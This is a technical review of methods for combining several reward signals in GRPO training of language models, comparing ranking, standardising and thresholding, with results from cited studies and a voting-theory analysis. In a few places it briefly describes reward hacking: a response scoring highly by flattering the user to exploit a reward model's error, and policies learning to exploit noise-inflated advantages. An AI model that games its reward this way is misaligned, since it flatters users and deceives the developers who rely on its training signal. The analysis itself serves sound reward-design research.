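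If all eight answers are correct, ranking still gives the lower ones negative advantages, and training makes those correct answers less likely. Niu and colleagues therefore cap how negative a correct answer's advantage can be and how positive a wrong answer's can be.

### Ballots from several judges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, use ranks to combine several judge models in a system from the Chinese company JD.com. They train a model with 35 billion parameters to control robots and smart toys. For each task, the training program samples eight trajectories, which are records of the agent's reasoning, actions and replies. Each judge then ranks all eight, so the judges don't need a common scale:

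1. Each judge sorts the trajectories into tiers, considering among other things whether the agent respected the product's limits and reached the user's goal. Trajectories in the same tier share the average of their ranks, and rank 1 is the best.
2. The program discards any invalid ballot completely and rescales the weights of the remaining judges to add up to 1.
3. It converts each rank to a score from 0 for last place to 1 for first, and takes the weighted average across judges.
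4. It ranks the trajectories again by this average, keeping ties.
5. It converts the new ranks to rewards between 0.3 and 1.

With $K$ for the number of trajectories and $\bar\rho_i$ for the rank from step 4, the reward is

$$R_i = 0.3 + 0.7 \cdot \frac{K - \bar\rho_i}{K - 1}$$

If models A and B in the earlier example were two judges with equal weights, the averages in step 3 would be 0.5 for a, 0.83 for b, 0.5 for c and 0.17 for d. Ranking these averages would put b first, a and c in a tie at 2.5, and d fourth. The rewards would then be 1 for b, 0.65 for a and c, and 0.3 for d.

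The second ranking discards the margins between the averages. If the judges had disagreed and b had led a and c by only 0.01, it would still have received 1, the same as if every judge had ranked it first. Adding the ranks without ranking again, as in rank normalisation, keeps these margins.

The judges' reward has a weight of 0.3 in the total. A model that grades each step of the agent's reasoning has a weight of 0.4, and a check on whether the agent's task list matches the user's goal has the remaining 0.3. These two signals enter as raw scores between 0 and 1, so unequal spreads are a problem again. When the judges' final ranking has a clear first and last place, the judges' reward adds 0.21 more to the total for first place than for last. If the reasoning grades in a group ran only from 0.7 to 0.8, they would make a difference of only 0.04, despite their larger weight.

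GRPO would normally cancel the 0.3 that every trajectory receives. But the program multiplies the total by penalties for bad formatting and excessive length, so a badly formatted trajectory also loses part of that 0.3. If every trajectory in a group breaks a hard rule, the program skips the update so that it doesn't reinforce the best of eight unacceptable trajectories.

The trained agent scored 77.4 on BFCL v4, a benchmark for using software tools, compared with 67.3 for the model it started from. Li and colleagues also changed the training data, distilled knowledge from other models and adjusted the advantages of individual tokens. They report no ablation of the reward design and acknowledge that their results don't show how much it contributed to the improvement.

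## What does ranking keep and lose compared with standardising each score?

Ranking puts several signals on a common scale. The main alternative is to standardise each signal within the group before adding them. Both methods stop a signal from dominating just because its scores are widely spread. Standardising keeps the gaps between successive scores in proportion, while ranking makes them all equal.

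### MO-GRPO and GDPO

MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) adds the standardised scores and uses the sum as the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues, who proposed the method, prove that each signal's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt{K}$ when the $K$ signals are uncorrelated and the group is very large. For two such signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations are 0.71, whereas adding the raw scores would give 0.20 and 0.98.

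With three or more signals, correlations between them can make their influence unequal again. Suppose a developer combines a safety classifier with two helpfulness models that always agree with each other and are unrelated to the classifier. By the general version of the theorem, each helpfulness model has a correlation of 0.89 with the combined score, while the safety classifier has a correlation of 0.45. Ranking has the same problem because it also counts the helpfulness signal twice.

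GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) adds weights and a final rescaling. For response $j$ to prompt $i$, with $\mu_k^{(i)}$ and $\sigma_k^{(i)}$ for the group's mean and standard deviation under signal $k$, the steps are

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mu_k^{(i)}}{\sigma_k^{(i)}}, \qquad S^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(i,j)} = \frac{S^{(i,j)} - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}$$

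The last step uses the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over all responses to all prompts in the batch, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. As with summed ranks, only the division has an effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

Using one divisor for the whole batch also preserves how much the signals agree. With two signals and weights of 1, the sums in a group have a standard deviation of 2 if the signals agree completely, 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are exact opposites. GDPO therefore makes larger updates where the signals agree. Ranking each signal and then applying GRPO's division within each group loses this difference. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that conflicting signals can shrink a group's divisor towards zero and turn noise into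 large advantages. Developers could avoid this by dividing the summed ranks by a batch-wide standard deviation, as GDPO does.

### Does summing first lose information?

The main argument for GDPO is that summing rewards before standardising them can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. For example, two responses with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce from pass/fail signals. GDPO produces more, and the gap widens as the number of responses or signals grows.

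In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores. They train models to caption images and score each caption from 0 to 1 for correctness, coverage and language. A caption with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 has the same total as one with 0.6 on all three. They prove that summing the scores first gives either caption the same advantage if the other captions in the group stay the same.

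Any weighted sum treats some combinations of scores as equally good, and it should if the developer has chosen the scales and weights well. Dividing a signal by $\sigma_k$ amounts to changing its weight in that group to $w_k/\sigma_k$, so standardising also produces ties whenever two responses have equal totals under the new weights. A larger number of distinct advantages doesn't mean they are better. The stronger reason to standardise is that the raw scales of learned reward models are arbitrary.

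### Results

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with summing the rewards before standardising on three tasks. Some of their results are below. For code, accuracy means the share of test cases passed.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second goal, GRPO | Second goal, GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% in the right format | 80.7% |
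| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% in the right format | 82.2% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B, two signals | 63.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% too long | 14.3% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B, three signals | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% too long | 15.8% |

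In the tool-calling experiments, the correctness signal ranged from −3 to 3 and the format signal was 0 or 1. GRPO without the standard deviation did worst on the smaller model, with 29.3% accuracy and no responses in the right format. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs.

For mathematics, the second signal rewarded answers of up to 4,000 tokens. Before training, the three models had AIME accuracies of 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%. Both methods lowered these accuracies while shortening answers, but GDPO lowered them less. Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten cases, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen cases.

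Standardising probably explains part of that consistency. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, standardising increases the gap between passing and failing the length check from 1 to 4.1. If half the answers are correct, the gap for correctness grows only to 2. With equal weights, being too long would therefore lower an answer's combined score about twice as much as being wrong. With ranks, both gaps would be 1.07.

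Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With that change, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, while GRPO reached 53.3%. In the coding experiments, which used the same rule, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks when there were two signals. With a third signal, for code that runs without errors, GDPO and GRPO had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO's code was less often too long or faulty.

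Other researchers have had less success with GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model with seven signals. Compared with GRPO, GDPO changed average accuracy by −0.01, −0.19, +0.12 and +1.60 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Their own method beat both, although it still sums the raw scores and changes only the divisor that all responses in a group share. So unequal scales may not have been the main problem in their experiment, where they set the weights by hand.

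*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's log, reports more negative results. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that prioritised correctness. The log attributes this to normalising five signals side by side, which diluted correctness. There is little evidence for that explanation, since one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a score for faithfulness to the prompt with a learned preference score. Faithfulness rose by 10.5% and preference by 3.5%, whereas training on either score alone lowered the other. This shows the benefit of using both scores, but it doesn't show that standardising them was necessary, because there was no comparison run that summed the raw scores.

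MO-GRPO did better than GRPO in the Japanese translation experiment. With Sarashina, GPT-4o mini preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 76.8% of the time, compared with 66% for GRPO's. The figures were 88.8% and 53% with Qwen, and 68.8% and 35.6% with Llama. MO-GRPO achieved little when the signals conflicted. Ichihara and colleagues also trained Qwen to follow general instructions, using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a score for staying near a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either one, with the reward model's score going from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome when both goals matter equally.

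### Outliers

Standardising the scores in the earlier four-response example, with the same equal weights, gives:

| Response | Standardised, A | Standardised, B | Average | Rank average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1.72 | −1.18 | 0.27 | 0 |
| b | −0.42 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| c | −0.57 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0 |
| d | −0.73 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.67 |

Response b is still first and d last, but a now beats c instead of tying with it, because a's 9.0 from A is far above A's other scores.

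Whether response a deserves this depends on why A scored it so highly. If a is far better than the other responses, ranking discards the most useful information in A's scores. If a instead exploits an error in A, for example by flattering the user, standardising lets a large error count for more than a small one. Ranking treats both cases alike because it uses only a's first place under A, not the size of its lead. B's low score for a is a reason to suspect an error, but B may be measuring a different quality.

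Standardising also limits outliers, though less strictly in large groups. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives an upper limit of $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$ for any advantage in a group of $G$ responses when the standard deviation divides by $G-1$. When it divides by $G$, the limit is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for four responses, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64. If GRPO standardises ranks without ties, the best response gets an advantage of 1.34, 1.53 and 1.71 in groups of those sizes, and never more than 1.73 in a group of any size. Choi and colleagues also warn that standardised rewards can become more sensitive to outliers as groups grow.

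Response a's standardised score from A is already close to the maximum possible in a group of four, so raising its raw score from 9 to 90 would barely change it. The other three responses' standardised scores from A would change more. They would all lie between −0.56 and −0.59, so the order of those responses would depend almost entirely on B. Their ranks from A would stay the same.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) addresses this side effect, in which one unsupported score shifts the baseline for the whole group. It assesses each response in two ways, uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the score is, and gives unreliable scores less influence. It can therefore treat a well-supported high score differently from a suspicious one, which neither ranking nor standardising can do from one set of scores.

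*HumorGen* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that ranking discards real differences between scores. Its jokes had Elo ratings, which are calculated from comparisons as in chess. The method originally used standardised scores because the uneven gaps between them reflect how strongly judges preferred one joke to another. The standardised advantages were strongly skewed, with a median of −0.48. Ranking moved the median to 0, while limiting the top two scores in each group before standardising left it at −0.48.

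### Near-ties

Ranking gives four nearly equal scores the same values as four widely spaced ones, but so does standardising:

| Raw scores | Rescaled ranks | Standardised | Centred only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 |

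Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.03 means that people would prefer the top response to the bottom one 50.7% of the time, while a gap of 9 means they would prefer it 99.99% of the time. Only centring, which subtracts the mean without dividing, keeps the difference between these gaps. If GRPO then standardises the total, that step removes the difference when there is only one signal, but in a mixture the near-tied signal still has little effect on the total.

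When a reward model gives a group of generated images nearly identical scores, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages, which the policy learns to exploit. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the gradient estimate's error, and this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the noise stays the same, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth makes the bound 100 times as high.

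The constant $\epsilon$ that some implementations add to the divisor helps only when the scores are almost exactly equal. The near-tied scores in the table have a standard deviation of 0.011, so adding 0.0001 would shrink the standardised values by only about 1%.

Ranking can also magnify small differences between scores when the group's scores are widely spread. Reward model A scored b, c and d at 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, close together compared with the 9.0 for a. Standardising keeps them close, at −0.42, −0.57 and −0.73, while ranking spreads them from 0.33 to −1. In a group of two, both methods give +1 and −1.

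Choi and colleagues amplify small differences on purpose, provided the order is reliable. A small gap can be reliable if the score is precise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that measures how closely a transcription matches the correct text. A response with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9, and the difference between them is real. A gap of the same size between two scores from a learned reward model might be noise, and neither ranking nor standardising distinguishes a real difference from noise.

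Developers can also improve the reward model itself. *SoliReward* (2025) trains a video reward model on pairs that people labelled as ties, as well as on pairs with a winner. This pulled the scores of similarly good videos together and reduced the advantages of the top-ranked ones.

Another option is to divide each signal by a fixed standard deviation, calculated once over a whole dataset. This balances the signals but keeps small differences between scores small, because the divisor doesn't shrink with the group's spread. Ichihara and colleagues tried it for translation, with means and variances from an older dataset. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO showed reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. But they also found that the means and variances differ between kinds of text, which can make learning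 unstable.

### When every response fails

Both methods discard the absolute level of the scores. Safety scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 get the same ranks and standardised values as 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Summing raw scores doesn't help, because GRPO reinforces a response solely for beating its group's average (*GRRM*, 2026). Rewarding the least bad response can be useful if it is a step towards a good one, but the policy gets no signal that the whole group was unacceptable.

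Yu and colleagues keep some information about the level by using a threshold. They train a model to answer questions about images and score each response on a list of criteria, from 0 to 1. They then rescale the scores for each criterion within the group:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \ell + \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(u - \ell)$$

The lower end $\ell$ is 0 if the group's lowest score is below the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, this gives:

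| Raw scores | Rescaled scores |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 (all fail) | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (mixed) | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 (all pass) | 0.5, 0.67, 0.83, 1 |

If all the scores are equal, every response gets 0 when they are below the threshold and 1 when they are above it.

The best response in a failing group can now score at most 0.5 instead of 1, but if this criterion were the only one, GRPO's standardisation would cancel that difference. In a mixture, the criterion's range is halved whenever the whole group is on one side of the threshold.

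A second rule sets a response's total reward to 0 if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion after rescaling. Most of the failing responses therefore get zero, but the best one scores exactly 0.5. If it fully meets the other essential criteria, it is the only response in the failing group with a reward above zero. Skipping the update, as JD.com's system does when every trajectory breaks a hard rule, would avoid this.

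The rescaling can also move a response across the threshold in a mixed group. With raw scores of 0.4, 0.55 and 1, the middle response passes, but its rescaled score is 0.25, which counts as a failure.

Yu and colleagues compared their complete method with training on a check of the final answer alone. Across three training datasets, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1, and from 77.4 to 78.2. The two methods also differ in what they score and how they combine it, so we can't credit the gains to the rescaling alone.

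### What each method ignores

The table shows which changes to the scores leave the advantages the same, and what each method discards as a result.

| Method | Changes that have no effect | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add raw scores, then standardise (GRPO) | Adding a constant to any signal; multiplying all signals by the same positive factor | The level of each signal and the spread of the total |
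| Add raw scores, then centre (Dr. GRPO) | Adding a constant to any signal | The level of each signal |
| Standardise each signal, then add (MO-GRPO, GDPO) | Adding a constant to any one signal or multiplying it by a positive factor, even differently for each prompt | The level and spread of each signal |
| Rank each signal, then add | Any strictly increasing transformation of any one signal, even a different one for each prompt | The level and spread of each signal, and the relative sizes of its gaps |
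| Rescale each signal with a threshold, then add (Yu and colleagues) | Adding a constant to any one signal or multiplying it by a positive factor, if its lowest and highest scores stay on the same sides of the threshold | The spread of each signal, and its level except for those two sides |

Standardising and ranking can give different results when a developer changes the form of a score. If A's scores in the four-response example were log-odds and the developer converted them to probabilities, the standardised averages would become 0.14 for a and 0.19 for c, so c would overtake a. The ranks would stay the same.

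## Do rank-based rewards train better models?

Several research teams have trained models on ranked scores and reported gains over standard GRPO. Most ranked the scores of a single reward model, so their experiments test whether the gaps between scores help or harm training, but not whether ranking is a good way to combine signals. Some teams also changed the size of the updates, the reward model or the amount of judging, which makes it harder to tell what effect the ranking had.

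### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues compared standard GRPO with GOPO, which gives the responses in a group evenly spaced advantages from 2 down to −2. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarising posts, chatting and following instructions. Each run used one of two open-source reward models, Skywork or QRM.

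For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies at the same training step. It picked a winner on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won most of these five criteria won the comparison. With the 8B model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% in chat, depending on the training step and the sampling temperature. Averaged over all the steps and temperatures they tested, GOPO's win rates were:

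| Model | Summaries | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| 4B | 53% | 53% |
| 8B | 57% | 53% |

GPT-5 therefore slightly preferred GOPO, most clearly for the 8B model's summaries. Choi and colleagues claim that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win no matter when training stops. Their own results contradict this, because at step 150 the 8B model trained with GOPO won only 47% of chat comparisons at two of the three temperatures. They sampled responses with several random seeds, but that doesn't measure how much two training runs of the same method would differ.

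The 4B model's lead on summaries also faded, from an average of 56% over the first four checkpoints to 50% over the last three. That would make sense if GOPO mainly learns faster and GRPO catches up. But the same model's lead in chat grew slightly, from 51% to 54%, so the lead doesn't always fade with training.

For instruction-following, a program checked whether responses met requirements such as a length limit. The 1.7B model's best score was higher with GOPO and came earlier in training.

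### Does GOPO need only half the steps?

Choi and colleagues also report that GOPO reaches GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps. It did so at step 250 of 500 in the 1.7B summary run, and at step 125 of the 200 they report in the 8B chat run.

The validation reward is the average score on prompts held out from training, but the scores come from the same reward model used to train the policy. GOPO raises this score faster, which doesn't show that its responses are better. GPT-5, a more independent judge, preferred GOPO's earlier checkpoint to GRPO's final one 50% to 53% of the time in five runs, so the two were about equally good.

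That is only an achievement if GRPO was still improving in the steps GOPO saved. Comparing the same GOPO checkpoint with both an earlier and the final version of GRPO gives a rough idea:

| Run | GOPO checkpoint | Win rate against GRPO at the same step | Win rate against final GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, summaries | Step 100 | 58% | 52% |
| 8B, chat | Step 125 | 54% | 53% |
| 1.7B, summaries | Step 250 | 54% | 52% |

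GRPO gained about six points on GOPO's checkpoint in the 8B summary run, so reaching that quality early had some value. In the other two runs it gained only one or two points, and win rates often vary by more than that between neighbouring checkpoints.

The other problem is that GOPO makes larger updates. Its advantages are about 31% larger than GRPO's in groups of eight, and would still be 17% larger in groups of 64.

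If GOPO's updates are also 31% larger, it would need fewer steps to cover the same distance. It would need 76% of the steps (1/1.31) if the updates all point in the same direction, and 58% (1/1.31²) if they are mostly random, because the squared distance then grows with the number of steps. These limits are crude, but they suggest that larger updates could account for much of the saving in steps.

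Adam, a common optimiser, complicates this because it divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels a constant factor such as 1.31. Larger advantages would then matter mainly by making the KL penalty relatively weaker. Choi and colleagues' proof doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only the random part of the gradient before the optimiser rescales it.

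They found that KL divergence rose faster with GOPO, so at the same training step, the GOPO policy had moved further from its starting point than the GRPO policy. For the larger models, they stopped training once the GOPO policy had moved as far as the 1.7B model did in 500 steps, when the GRPO policy had moved less. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would remove this difference. It would also be useful to standardise GOPO's ranks so that both methods had the same average squared advantage.

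### The same reward model with raw and ranked scores

Niu and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to write, using either the raw scores of a reward model or the same model's scores converted to ranks between 0 and 1. If GRPO standardised both, as it normally does, the average squared advantage was the same. They evaluated the results on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks with its own judge model:

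| Reward model | Raw scores | Ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Niu and colleagues' ranking model | — | 81.33 |

The policy scored 70.90 before reinforcement learning. Ranking improved the result with both existing reward models and in all six writing categories, by 0.13 to 1.83 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the twelve category results come from only two pairs of training runs.

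The much higher score in the last row, 81.33, comes from using a different reward model, which reads four responses together and ranks them. Niu and colleagues built its training data from another reward model's scores, but when those scores put a wrong answer above a right one, they asked a stronger language model for the order instead. The result suggests that using a better reward model can matter far more than converting an existing one's scores to ranks.

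### Judges that compare responses

Wang and colleagues tested their win counts against the usual score from a generative reward model, which is the probability the model assigns to a response being better than a single reference response. They counted wins either within the group or against eight fixed responses from a reference model.

Their main experiments trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight. The results below are for a reward model of the same size, with a policy that reasons before it answers:

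| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight fixed responses | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended answers, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. GPT-5 compared the AlpacaEval 2 answers with another model's, so the improvement wasn't just in the score used for training.

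However, counting wins also uses more judgements than the usual score. After a reward model has written out its reasoning, its probability for the verdict is often close to 0 or 1, so the usual score is little more than a single win or loss. Counting wins combines up to seven comparisons within the group, or eight against the fixed responses. Combining them would reduce noise even if ranking itself had no benefit. The missing control would average the probabilities over the same eight comparisons.

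Counting a response's wins against the fixed responses did slightly better on all three benchmarks than counting its wins within the group. It did so even though it doesn't rank the group directly, since several responses can beat the same number of fixed ones. More voting also helped. Both results are consistent with the additional comparisons causing much of the gain.

In a second experiment, with a Qwen policy and a smaller reward model, the gains were less consistent. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.9 to 33.2 when the reward was based on wins within the group, and to 34.5 when it was based on wins against fixed responses. But on MATH-500, the model trained on wins within the group scored 48.0, slightly below the 48.8 for the model trained on the usual probability score.

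*GRRM* also moves the comparison into the reward model, this time for machine translation. Its reward model reads all the translations in a group, writes an analysis and gives scores that follow its ranking. The experiment trained the same Qwen policy with several reward models, and a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the translations:

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
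| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Generative model scoring one translation at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Generative model judging the group together | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

All three reward models were trained on translations between Chinese and English. With the first two, the policy tended to write English even when the prompt asked for another language. Converting their scores to ranks would not have reliably prevented this, because a reward model that scores an English response highest also ranks it first.

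The group model's advantage is therefore that it ranks translations correctly more often. On difficult pairs, it ranked the expert's translation above a machine's in 74% of cases, compared with 38% for the generative model that scores translations one at a time. That model often gave both translations the same score, which counted as an error. But the two models learned from different annotations, so judging translations as a group may not explain the whole gap.

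### Noisy scores from one judge

Ranking removes the size of a judge's errors but keeps any error in the order. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured how consistently a judge ranks the same responses. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response, from 1 to 10. The median Kendall's W, which is 1 if the repeated rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they have nothing in common, was 0.614. For some responses, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the same response could get a 2 one time and a 10 the next.

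Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), turns each score into a series of pass/fail checks. A score of 7 passes the checks for "at least 1" to "at least 7" and fails the rest. ODRPO calculates an advantage for each check and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if response $i$ scores at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that check. A check contributes nothing if all responses pass it or all fail it.

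This keeps more information than a ranking. A gap of four points spans four checks, so it still counts for more than a gap of one. For that reason, splitting up the score doesn't do much about outliers by itself. Take scores of 3, 7, 8 and 8, where the 3 is a mistake. With equal weights, and after rescaling to the same overall spread as GRPO, the advantages are almost unchanged:

| Score | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights |
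| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −1.70 | −1.71 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 8 (two responses) | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The weights therefore matter. Patel and colleagues give more weight to checks that about half the group passes. One version also gives less weight to checks below the group's median score, which limits the effect of a mistaken low score like the 3.

That version raised the average over three benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.1% for a 7B Qwen model, and from 44.2% to 44.9% for a 4B model. The benchmarks measured factual accuracy, chat quality and instruction-following. The gains are small, but the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

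Patel and colleagues also tried MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With this division, ODRPO reached a chat win rate of 57.2% using one judge score per response, while ordinary MaxRL reached 54.6% using up to 32. But MaxRL was a weak baseline here, since ordinary GRPO reached 56.9% with one score.

### Several signals at once

Niu and colleagues come closer to combining several signals by rank in their mathematics experiments, where they sort answers by correctness, then length, then their ranking model's order. On eight mathematics benchmarks, adding the bonus for rank raised average accuracy from GRPO's 53.4% to 55.4% for a 1.5B model, and from 62.9% to 65.9% for an 8B model. But the GRPO baseline used only correctness, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of ranking the signals from the benefit of having more of them.

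A control with random ranks suggests that much of the gain had another cause. Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each set. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 36.3% |
| Random order within correct and wrong answers | 37.5% |
| Order from the ranking model | 38.0% |

Ranking answers in random order gave more than two thirds of the improvement. The more likely explanation is the limit Niu and colleagues put on advantages, which keeps a correct answer's advantage at or above −0.001 and a wrong answer's at or below 0.001. Without it, GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight correct answers. With random ranks and this limit, training makes some of those answers more likely and barely discourages the others. If all eight are wrong, it makes some less likely and barely encourages the others. Niu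 and colleagues instead credit the rule that correct answers outrank wrong ones, but GRPO's correctness reward already ensures that.

Results for different group sizes partly support this explanation. With 16 responses per prompt, GRPO and the ranked method tied at 55.4%, which fits the explanation because larger groups should more often contain both right and wrong answers. But the ranked method led by 0.4 points with four responses and by 1.0 with eight, even though unanimous groups should be more common with four.

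Wang and colleagues also combine two signals when the policy reasons before answering. They multiply the number of wins by 0.1 and add 1 if the response has the required format. Performance was stable for multipliers from 0.05 to 0.5 but fell above 1. They attribute the drop to amplified noise, but GRPO would cancel the multiplier if wins were the only reward. With the format reward included, the multiplier changes how much wins count relative to format. Seven wins add 0.7 with a multiplier of 0.1 and 7 with a multiplier of 1, while the required format adds 1 in both cases.

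None of the studies reviewed here compares a ranked mixture of several learned reward models with a standardised mixture of the same models. JD.com's system combines rankings from several judges but has no ablation of the reward, and the GDPO experiments compare standardised rewards with raw ones. The gains from ranking one reward model's scores don't show that ranking is also better for a mixture, because ranking one model's scores changes only how strongly training favours each response over the next. Ranking each model's scores before combining them can also change which response comes first, for example when an outlier score from one model would otherwise outweigh the scores from the others.

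A direct test would train the same policy with the same reward models and weights, using standardised scores in one version and ranks in the other. Both versions would need the same final rescaling and several training seeds. A judge that isn't one of the combined reward models would need to compare the resulting policies at equal KL divergence.

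## What do the weights mean once the scores are ranks?

Adding weighted ranks is an old voting rule, the Borda count, with reward signals as the voters and sampled responses as the candidates. A signal's weight is how much its vote counts. That definition is simple, but voting theory also explains why the weights often don't have the effect a developer expects.

### The Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates. A candidate gets one point from a voter for every candidate ranked below it, so with $G$ candidates the favourite gets $G-1$ points and the last gets none. The candidate with the most points wins.

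If $b_{ik}$ is the number of points response $i$ gets under signal $k$, with half a point for each tie, then its rescaled rank is $2b_{ik}/(G-1) - 1$ and the weighted sum of ranks is

$$R_i = \frac{2}{G-1}\sum_k w_k\, b_{ik} - \sum_k w_k$$

GRPO's standardisation removes the factor in front and the term at the end, because both are the same for every response in the group. Weighted Borda points therefore give the same advantages as weighted ranks.

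A weight is therefore the value of one place in a signal's ranking. With 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, gaining two places on safety offsets losing three on helpfulness. A response that ranks above another on every signal always gets the higher total. But a very low rank on one signal carries no extra penalty. With equal weights, a response that comes first on helpfulness and last on safety gets the same total as one in the middle on both.

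### A third response can reverse the order of two others

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a medical question. Response x is safer and response y is more helpful. With weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, x gets 0.6 points and y gets 0.4, so GRPO gives x an advantage of +1 and y −1.

Now add a third response, z, which is less safe than both and comes between them on helpfulness. The order on safety is x, y, z, and the order on helpfulness is y, z, x:

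| Response | Points for safety | Points for helpfulness | Weighted points | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.46 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | +0.93 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

GRPO now reinforces response y most strongly, although neither x nor y has changed. Response z is worse than y on both signals, but it ranks between y and x on helpfulness, so x is now two places behind y instead of one. On safety, y is still one place behind x.

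Such reversals are hard to avoid. By Arrow's theorem, a classic result in voting theory, any rule that ranks three or more candidates using only voters' rankings and respects unanimous preferences must sometimes let a third candidate affect the order of two others, unless it always follows one voter. Sorting by one signal and using the others only to break ties avoids the reversal, but it gives that signal nearly all the power.

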